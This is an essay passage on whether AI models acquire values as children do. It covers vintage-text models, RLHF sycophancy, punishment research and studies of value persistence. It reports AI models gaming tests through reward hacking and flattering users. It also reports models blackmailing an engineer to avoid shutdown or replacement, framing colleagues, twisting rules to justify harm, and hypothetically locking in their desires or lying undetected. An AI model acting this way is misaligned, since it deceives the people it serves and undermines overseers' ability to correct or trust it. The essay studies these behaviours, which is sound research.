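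Researchers can test whether a model takes its values from its training text by changing that text. Since 2025, several groups have built models trained only on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on books, parliamentary debates, court records and other texts from 1700 to 1913.

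If pretraining passes on values, these models should have old-fashioned ones, and their makers say they do. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may therefore offend users. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects one possible worldview of 1913 and may produce text that modern readers find offensive.

A psychological experiment gives indirect support. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 British and American adults to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants also guessed how their model would finish sentences about moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support the household.

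Before and after the study, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had interacted with talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. The first group presumably found talkie's opinions worse than they had expected. But they also knew the model was from 1930, and the ratings measure their view of the past, not the model's values.

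A better test would be to ask the same moral questions of two models that differ only in the age of their training texts. Yakura and colleagues say no such pair exists. Levine and colleagues came fairly close by building a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages. The two models still differ in more than the age of their texts, since the old texts contain many scanning errors and cover different subjects. So far, the report on talkie compares the models' abilities but not their answers to moral questions.

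Keeping modern values out is also difficult. Talkie's makers taught it to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Claude to judge its answers, and they accept that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking the wording of every sample answer from a document written before 1913. Even so, information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached their model, because later volumes of some long-running publications were included in the collection by mistake. They point out that more recent social values could get in the same way and would be harder to detect than a date.

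Retraining an existing model on old books seems to have a less consistent effect. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) trained modern models further on books from one decade at a time. On prompts about women and their fiancés, 80% of the answers from the 1950s version of Google's Gemini were classified as heterosexual, compared with 56% from the 2010s version. On prompts about men and their fiancés, the figures were 80% and 78%. These models had already been trained on a great deal of modern text, which may be why the old books had little effect on some answers.

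A model of an era's writing also doesn't represent everyone who lived then. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved, and that imitating texts may not reproduce the minds behind them. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the characters that talkie produces tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, many of them in London. These were the people who got into print, whereas a child of the same period would have learned much of its morality from a mother or a neighbour who never published anything.

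The limited evidence consistently suggests that models get many of the values they express from their training text. This supports the claim that text can partly serve as a scaffold. It also suggests that the network has no built-in preference for kindness, since similar networks will express the morality of whoever wrote their training text. Children in 1930 also absorbed the prejudices of their time, but some of them later met the people they had learned to look down on and changed their minds. A model trained on writing from that time can imitate a character who changes his mind, but it never meets those people itself.

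### Whether forced imitation can replace innate machinery

According to the detached lever argument, a kind upbringing works only on a learner with the machinery to respond to it. Pretraining avoids much of this objection because the training procedure adjusts the network directly whenever a prediction is wrong, so the learner doesn't need to want approval. For example, talkie took on the opinions of people now long dead without having to be built to like them.

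*Foom & Doom 2* concedes this for current models. Byrnes thinks that models with human-like behaviour also have the human-like desires and habits that underlie it. Most people who act kindly in real life or in text are not planning to betray someone, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

A model fresh from pretraining may, like the simulated people with an α of zero, place no value on norms for their own sake. Unlike them, it has no payoff of its own that following a norm could reduce. When it writes a story, it can have a character follow a norm simply because that is a likely continuation of the text.

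However, a child's drives influence whom the child copies, as well as helping the child absorb culture. Developers have to make that choice for a model when they select its training documents and persona. A child's drives also keep working in new situations, so a child may still feel distressed on seeing a kind of suffering that nobody has ever mentioned. A model would have to predict how a kind character would react, and would act well only if it predicted correctly and kept playing that character.

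Later training can also give the model an incentive to behave badly. Byrnes worries most about reinforcement learning that rewards success at a task by whatever means. RLHF can remove rude or incoherent behaviour, but it can't easily distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that will end when a better opportunity arises, because the two look the same to human raters. Rewarding success might then favour the temporary kind. Byrnes thinks a favourable balance between lasting and temporary kindness comes entirely from human text, so it should get worse as that text influences the finished system less.

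Forced imitation therefore answers the objection only for systems that still get most of their behaviour from imitation. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects could read everything that talkie and Claude have read and learn what people are like without becoming like them, unless developers had first worked out how to build in social instincts.

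## Human feedback and instruction as a substitute for caregivers

Pretraining corrects a model's predictions but not its conduct. Post-training comes closer to what a caregiver does, because people judge the model's own answers. Developers also show the model how they want it to answer, and some now explain why. These people are socialized adults, so post-training is probably the part of AI development that takes the place of an upbringing, if any part does.

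### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already trained on example conversations. The process then has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person (the rater) picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. The reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts the raters' choices.
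3. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, since unlimited training on the score tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula for the second step:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

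The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

In the ideal case, the third step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose users ask for an opinion on their poems, and the model starts out frank 80% of the time and flattering 20%. If raters prefer the flattering answer 73% of the time, its score is 1 higher. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7, which raises its probability from 20%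 to 40%. With β at 3, it multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises the probability to 83%. A higher β can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

The result also depends on how likely each behavior was after pretraining. If the model had initially flattered people in only one in a thousand answers, training with β at 1 would raise that to less than three in a thousand.

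### Raters and caregivers

Suppose a six-year-old breaks a window with a ball and tells his father that a friend did it. The father can look at the window, ask the friend, and notice that his son won't meet his eye. A rater usually sees only a request and some answers. If an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, the rater may not have time to look it up, and that answer may score better than an honest "I don't know".

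The father also knows his son, and may have learned that scolding has little effect on him and that praise works better. A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of what the model being trained has done before. On the other hand, developers can put a model through thousands of invented temptations and read the results, which no parent can do with a child.

A father correcting his child can explain that a friend will be blamed for something he didn't do. A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the better answer was both kinder and shorter, the choice doesn't show which quality mattered. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, and it can be consistently wrong in the same direction if kind answers also tend to be short.

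The judges also differ. The father will live with his son for years and has good reason to care how he turns out. A reward model is trained on the choices of many strangers, each of whom deals with the AI only briefly, and it then scores far more answers than they ever saw.

Finally, the boy wants his father to think well of him. Feedback can train a language model without the model wanting anything from its raters, because feedback, like pretraining, adjusts the network directly. The boy's wish for approval can also continue after his father stops paying attention, whereas what remains in the model after training depends on what the adjustments happened to strengthen.

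How much this matters depends on how much of a model's conduct comes from feedback. Researchers at Google DeepMind took versions of two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and trained them further on example answers. They compared these with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training. The two sets behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, in refusing dangerous requests, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models. If it does, example answers are a closer substitute for caregivers than the scores used in reinforcement learning, though those examples also reflect somebody's judgement about how an assistant should behave.

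### Judges who prefer agreement

A caregiver or rater who rewards flattery will probably get more of it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an earlier analysis of Anthropic's comparison data found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to rely on.

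Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models encourage this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

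The reward models scored the truth higher on most questions, so a model trained on them would mostly learn to tell the truth, but on a large minority of questions it would learn to agree with the user's mistake. The researchers checked this by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others.

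Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. An agreeable answer can seem more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake and believe the answer is correct. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. They haven't tested this prediction. If it holds, it would be a problem for chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings. A child whose only teacher is a parent with strong and mistaken opinions is in a similar position.

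### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

Even accurate feedback leaves the learner to work out which rule it broke. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised this problem in a chatroom conversation that he and Yudkowsky later published. In his example, a child whose parents punish him for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Alexander said that most people develop at least some real aversion to stealing, while a few, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught. He asked why Yudkowsky expected AI systems to turn out like those few.

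Yudkowsky answered with his fur-coat argument. He said human brains come with ready-made parts for building morality, which the right upbringing brings out, and that an AI system lacks these parts.

Alexander offered an explanation that requires no special mechanism. A five-year-old who wants a cookie tries two rules, "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught." He is bad at sneaking, so he gets caught even when he thinks he won't. His brain settles on "never steal" because that rule works better, and he never tests it again.

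Suppose, as a made-up example, that a stolen cookie is worth 1 to a child, and that getting caught means losing the cookie and receiving a punishment worth −5. Stealing when no one seems to be watching is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. A clumsy child who gets caught half the time does better with the rule "never steal". A teenager who gets caught one time in twenty would do better to steal when no one seems to be watching, but on Alexander's account he no longer checks.

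Yudkowsky accepted that a child might learn in this way never to press a red button, and never discover that pressing it is fine if the child also presses a blue button. But he thought stealing was different, because people have built-in machinery for it. As evidence, he cited a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, and do much better when the rule is about catching a cheat than when it is about letters and numbers. He also granted that humans have an imperfect "unless I get caught" clause, since children test what they can get away with.

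Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy whatever in the brain makes children learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky said this wouldn't work with anything like current methods. He estimated that the genome has room for only about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain. Those instructions evolved slowly, and a separate learning process fills in the rest during childhood. In AI training, one procedure does both jobs in a much larger network. He added that even if one or three of these things went just as they do in children, it would not be enough to save us.

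The card puzzle is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky made it sound. Someone can be good at spotting other people's cheating and still want to cheat, as a skilled thief might. People also get far more practice with social rules than with rules about letters and numbers, so some of the difference in performance may be learned.

Alexander's explanation does not easily account for what children do when nobody is looking. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work*, researchers told 372 children not to look at a toy behind them and left each child alone for a minute. A hidden camera showed that 67.5% of them looked. Many children had evidently not adopted a rule of always obeying, though peeking at a toy is much less serious than theft. The researchers then asked the children whether they had peeked. Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes—But That’s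 All Your Fault* reports that telling children that honesty was right, or that it would please the adult, made them far more truthful than threatening to punish them.

Harsh punishment may even teach the wrong rule. The National University of Singapore (2026) describes two studies that followed families over time. In one, with 479 families, children with stricter and more controlling fathers at age four and a half were more likely to cheat at a dart game at six. In the other, with 302 families, harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine, so each seems to increase the other. Both studies were observational, and strict parents might pass on genes that make children anxious and more inclined to hide things.

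Kinder methods seem to do better. *Whether children lie depends on the social environment, says study* (2024) reports that children who had taken part in a mentoring programme at primary school were more honest many years later. Such mentoring, for example taking a child to the zoo once a week, does not rely mainly on punishment.

So punishment alone probably doesn't explain why most people have a real aversion to stealing. The aversion could come from Yudkowsky's innate parts, or from everything else that adults do, including setting an example and saying what they think is right. All the children in these studies had both the innate parts and adults who did these things.

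### What models learn from cheating

Models that learn by trial and error often find ways to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made reward hacking the only way to succeed. They gave 103 programming problems to the open model Llama 3.3 70B and altered the tests so that a correct program would fail. The instructions included hints about ways to cheat, such as making the program stop before the tests ran.

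By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in scenarios unrelated to programming, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Training on a repaired version of the problems, where cheating was impossible, did not have this effect.

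Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but they did about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Similarly, a boy learns nothing about stealing when he takes a cookie after his grandmother has told him to help himself.

Both groups of models got the same reward for the same act but learned different things from it. The answer to Alexander's question therefore depends on what the learner takes the rewarded act to be, as well as on the rewards themselves. These models presumably got that understanding from human writing, in which people who cheat on tests tend to do other bad things too.

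This result is partly encouraging. If training can teach a model to be a generally bad character, it might also teach one to be generally good, rather than just teach it tricks for satisfying a judge. But the judge in this experiment was an automatic test that the model could easily fool. Yudkowsky worries about systems that can fool people, and about what those systems do once nobody can punish them, which no experiment on current models can show directly.

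### Actions, reasons and advice

Anthropic has tested whether explanations work better than examples of good behaviour alone. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in made-up dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response.

Researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had tools and a task, it seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in that story might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

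The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Next, they produced new examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained why it was refusing. To get these, they told the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about ethics, then deleted that instruction before training. In a third version, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

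| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

(The percentages are averages over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.)

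Every example in the second row showed the right action, but the model learned fairly little from them. The last row is more surprising, because giving advice to a worried user looks nothing like choosing not to blackmail someone, and the advice training used only one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, learned something closer to a rule against misbehaving in those scenarios. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike them.

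The content of the advice mattered more than its subject. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, even though the users' dilemmas were the same.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude from this that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action itself. That is plausible, but the examples with reasoning differed in other ways too. For the best ones, the writer was also instructed to be honest, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have been better in general. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results with exactly 8,000 in each set.

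When the researchers used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose the best refusals, the resulting model did even worse than the one trained on ordinary refusals. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should act in these situations. A caregiver may also give bad advice about a temptation they have never faced, but can usually tell that blackmail is wrong.

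Anthropic also taught the constitution more directly, by training a model on documents discussing it and on stories about AI characters who behave well, much as Tice and colleagues had done with smaller models. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and none were written to resemble the tests. The best version still blackmailed someone in 19% of tests, down from 65%, which is a large improvement for a model that had only read about good behaviour.

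After reading the documents, models gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" So a model can describe what its character is supposed to believe without fully taking on that character. Kutasov and colleagues also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

The results with advice suggest that reasons help a model in cases nobody has mentioned, as they might help a child. They don't show that the model cares about the reasons, since a model that had only learned to continue thoughtful text thoughtfully would probably score well too.

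### The same examples with different explanations

A clearer test of explanations keeps the examples the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them on the grounds that good things should be affordable, and the other on the grounds of favouring American culture.

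Researchers trained one small model on documents about one specification of values, and another on documents about a different specification. Both models then went through identical training on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned.

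This bears on Alexander's question of whether a punished child learns "don't steal" or "don't get caught." Both rules fit the child's experience of punishment, so someone who explains the rule beforehand could affect which one the child learns. But a child who likes cookies has a reason to prefer "don't get caught," whereas the cheese models had nothing to gain by choosing one explanation over the other.

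Li and colleagues also tried their method on scenarios where a model working for a company learns that it may be replaced. They wrote a specification, based partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, that explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Training on documents about this specification, combined with ordinary training on good answers, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither kind of training reduced it nearly as much alone. But the second model did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough examples that included reasoning.

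The researchers also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions worked better than the bare list. One model trained on the bare rules twisted them to justify harmful actions 20% of the time, compared with 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The other model's rates were much lower throughout, so the advantage of explanations over detailed rules may be small in practice.

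Explanations can also fail without anyone noticing. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking and defended the idea in debates. But after it learned to cheat on the programming problems, it also behaved badly in the other scenarios. Its average misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

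Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. When they used documents to link cheating to particular ethical views previously unconnected with it, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. The cheese experiment also involved a new association. It seems easier to teach a model what an unfamiliar lesson means than to change what it already associates with a familiar one. A model's agreement when questioned is weak evidence that the association has changed, much as a child can recite a rule and still break it.

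### Copying what nobody requires

Caregivers also help children see which of the many things people do are required. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can work this out for themselves. They had a small model join two others discussing difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a smiley face or replacing "because" with an invented word. Otherwise they replied "No response."

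The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule from a record of earlier discussions, even with a leading model, Claude Sonnet. It did better when an added component edited its messages to fit the group. With the best model running this component, the messages followed the rule about 69% of the time.

The researchers then gave the other two models habits unrelated to the rule, such as writing in lower case or using a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomer copied these habits too, and the versions that were best at following the rule also copied the most. Components that used information about which messages had met with silence copied somewhat less but didn't solve the problem. In one case, the component wrote a description of the group's rule that included both the real requirement and all the irrelevant habits.

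In a final experiment, the newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and the others had habits that would use up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer could have ignored the sonnets, followed the rule and answered the question, but its accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply. Wynn and colleagues infer from the falling scores that it kept copying the others, though the word limit alone may have caused some of the difficulty.

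Children copy unnecessary actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, this begins between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood. In a typical experiment, an adult does something useless, such as tapping a box, before opening it to get a prize. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that most children copy both actions. If a puppet then opens the box without tapping it, children often object that the puppet did it wrong. So they seem to regard the tapping as part of the proper way to open the box, rather than as a step needed to get the prize.

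Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike models, copy selectively. They cite a study in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside. A new model as selective as these children could have ignored any habit that only one of the other models had.

Children aren't always discerning about what they copy. Zhao (2023) found that children given a goal, such as building a tower, copied an adult's actions faithfully even when they lost many marshmallows by doing so. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and copied useless actions almost indiscriminately. So children and models probably differ in degree, but these experiments don't measure the difference, because no one has given children and models the same task.

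Indiscriminate copying may be useful at first because it lets a child quickly pick up customs whose purpose isn't obvious, such as shaking hands or taking off shoes at the door. The child can correct mistakes later if someone points them out. Wynn and colleagues deliberately used silence because stating the rule would have turned the task into following instructions, and real groups often do show disapproval by going quiet. A child who meets such a silence can usually go home and ask what it meant.

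## Whether acquired values last after the teaching ends

The children who were offered a mentor in the German programme kept most of their gain in prosociality for two years after it ended. But they spent those years at home and at school among people who like generous children and complain about greedy ones, and those people may have continued the teaching.

Most adults are in the same position. A woman who leaves her village for a job in the capital no longer has her parents watching her, but she has colleagues, neighbours and a landlord. Most of them grew up with rules much like hers and will react if she breaks them. Her generosity may also change with the people around her, as it did for the Hadza adults who moved between camps. So most of the evidence from humans is about values that other people keep supporting, and very little of it shows whether values last without that support.

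People who live in isolation and people with unchecked power come closer to the missing case. Byrnes discusses both in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says both groups tend to go off the rails, so kindness probably needs at least an occasional real experience of winning approval or getting caught. An AI far more capable than people could lie without any risk of discovery. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character.

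Byrnes also considers his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which seems to support the pessimist. But he hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right, so his main motive seems to be pride in being honest and correct. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

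These examples are weak evidence either way. People with unchecked power often sought it, so they may have been ruthless before they gained it. Isolated people may behave strangely because loneliness has harmed them, even if their values are intact.

### Learning that continues after childhood

Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI systems to keep learning throughout their use, as people do. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but a child who later moves to a distant city may find, over the years, that quite different habits and beliefs suit them better. Developers could choose an AI's "childhood" but not the world it enters afterwards. Byrnes argues that, given enough time, the AI would settle into whatever suited its rewards and surroundings, so as a first approximation developers should mostly forget about the childhood.

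The argument depends on a distinction between learning facts and acquiring desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda adds to what a person knows without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. If the second kind of learning never stops, old desires remain subject to the innate drives, and a desire that no longer brings any reward tends to fade.

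Compassion may be partly protected from fading when other people are absent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when people are physically present, and pauses this learning when they are not. If so, someone who could profit by harming a distant stranger would still find the thought of the stranger's pain unpleasant, and wouldn't gradually learn that such harm is fine. This is a hypothesis about brain circuits, though, and Byrnes has since qualified it. A pause in learning can also preserve a phobia, so it matters more that the innate reward responds to other people's feelings in the first place.

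Byrnes also qualifies the claim that childhood hardly matters. People who grow up in very different religions and cultures end up with different ideas of a good life. They might converge if they had unlimited time and knew all the alternatives, but nobody does. An AI might also do something irreversible while it still had its early desires, or try to keep those desires from changing.

People already try to keep their desires from changing to some extent. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. An AI could avoid experiences for the same reason, or change its own code so that its desires stopped updating, which would be much easier than brain surgery. An AI with long-term aims would often have a reason to do this. Byrnes imagines a man in a similar position, who is leading a long disarmament project and turns down a drug that would make him content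 with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. Byrnes thinks this tendency is strong but not inevitable, since many people are glad that their values have changed with age.

If an AI did lock in its desires, it would protect them from change, whether they were good or bad. The outcome would be decided by which came first, and that could depend on small details of the training or even on chance. Byrnes doubts that the good ones would usually come first. An AI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react immediately to how it seems.

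Locking in good values also has drawbacks, because the AI can't make moral progress and its fixed values may stop making sense in a changed world. But if its values are left open, nobody can predict what it will want after great changes in technology and understanding. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards leaving values open, as human societies do.

### Copies that share one fate

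How long early lessons last should depend partly on how many there were and how many contrary lessons follow. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model from evolutionary theory.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to send a confidential document to a person who may not be entitled to see it. The assistant can do the task by sending the document, or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it. In the model, many copies of this assistant face the same choice. In each generation, the environment rewards one action. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

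All the copies have the same outcome, because the same action wins for everyone in a given generation. Something similar happened when OpenAI withdrew every copy of the GPT-4o version that flattered users at once.

If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%, a single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always does the task. But if all the copies do that, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The population can survive both kinds of generation if some copies do the task and others behave well.

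To find the best division, let f be the share of copies that do the task, and p the probability that the environment rewards the task. The population multiplies by mf when the task wins and by m(1 − f) when conduct wins. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), or f = p. In the fastest-growing population, therefore, 80% of copies do the task and 20% observe the rule. The table shows four populations over ten generations, with m set to 2. Eight of the generations reward the task and two reward conduct.

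| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that one copy earns a reward | Final size (starting size = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The 80% population grows fastest, even though a copy in it earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than a copy that always does the task.

The result describes what selection favours, which may differ from what people ought to want. If people reward leaking documents a fifth of the time, the fastest-growing population leaks a fifth of the time, and if they never reward it, the fastest-growing population never leaks. When an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete, selection favours copies that always do the task, even if they break rules.

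### How many contrary lessons it takes

The agent in the model doesn't know p in advance. It learns by counting, separately for each kind of situation, how often the environment has rewarded each action. Before any experience it has what statisticians call a Beta prior, which works like a few imaginary lessons. A Beta(1,1) prior amounts to one imaginary lesson in favour of each action, so the agent starts out at 50%. After n real lessons, c of which favoured good conduct,

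chance of good conduct = (1 + c) / (2 + n)

Brennan and colleagues call this learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards. Suppose that 180 out of 200 lessons favour good conduct. The chance of good conduct is then 181/202, or about 0.90. Next, the developers move the agent to an environment that rewards only the task. After t lessons there, the chance is 181/(202 + t):

- after 50 task-only lessons, 181/252, or 0.72
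- after 160 task-only lessons, 181/362, or 0.50

Good conduct started with 180 lessons in its favour and 20 against, so it takes 160 opposing lessons to reduce it to an even chance. In this sense, thorough teaching lasts. But the decline is steepest at the start, and almost half of the drop occurs in fewer than a third of those lessons.

The first lapse can come much earlier than the halfway point. Suppose people have never rewarded breaking a certain rule, and an inspector checks one copy's choice each time the situation comes up in the task-only environment. After 100 lessons in good conduct, it takes 100 contrary lessons to give the agent an even chance of breaking the rule, but the inspector will more likely than not see a lapse within the first 12. After 1,000 good lessons, the figures are 1,000 and 37, so ten times as much teaching delays the first lapse only about threefold. If the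 inspector checks 100 copies each time, a lapse becomes likely within about four contrary lessons, even after 1,000 good ones.

All of this assumes that the agent never forgets. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new lesson. Seven task-only lessons are enough to make this agent break the rule at least half the time, however long its earlier education was.

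Developers could instead give the agent a stronger prior, which is the closest thing in the model to an innate drive. If the agent started with 10,000 imaginary lessons in favour of a rule and then received 100 real ones, it would take about 10,100 contrary lessons before it was as likely to break the rule as to follow it, though a first lapse would become likely after about 119. An infinitely strong prior is an absolute prohibition that no later training can undo. But if the designers were wrong, and people want the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population with an absolute prohibition dies out after 20 such situations on average.

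The results depend on strong assumptions. The population must be so large that chance never removes a small minority, and people's judgements must stay the same over time. The agent can tell which situation it is in, sees correctly which action people rewarded, and cannot fool them. It also can't ask whether the recipient is allowed to see the document. The shared-fate assumption matters most for the 80/20 result. If each copy's fate depended only on its own customer, always doing the task would be best, and if the fate were shared only half the time, the best share would be 88%.

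### Small networks that remember and forget

Brennan and colleagues tested some of this on small neural networks. Each network took as input the stakes for the task and for the rule, and output a probability of doing the task. In 60 of the 144 situations, people never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks first received about 139 lessons per situation from simulated human judgements, then about 21 that rewarded only the task.

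Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. One kept training on its whole history, a technique called replay. By the end of the task-only phase, it broke the 60 firm rules about 12% of the time, close to the counting agent's 13%. Similar networks without replay broke them more than 97% of the time after just three or four task-only lessons per situation.

Replay also preserved bad lessons. When the network with replay first received about 14 task-only lessons per situation, it still broke the firm rules about 10% of the time after a long period of human teaching. A network without replay fell below that rate within about 30 lessons in total.

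These networks are tiny, and the researchers do not claim that language models work the same way, but they propose an experiment to find out. One difference that seems likely to matter is that language models often carry a lesson over into unrelated situations. The counting agent keeps its lessons about different situations separate, so bad lessons about documents don't affect how it treats money.

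### Later training of language models

Language models are trained in stages, so researchers can check whether what a model learns in one stage lasts through the next. Some results suggest that good behaviour is fragile. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites research in which further training on harmless material made models less safe and less willing to admit that they didn't know something. Even small amounts could do this.

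*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation that its researchers call elasticity. They measure how well a model can compress a set of text, which depends on how well it predicts that text. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of a small dataset worsens more than its compression of a large one. Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment training, so the model tends to keep the behavior it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned later. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The researchers couldn't afford to test it systematically across the whole course of training.

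Claude 4's blackmail in tests may be an example, since Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave. They also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning, which counts against this.

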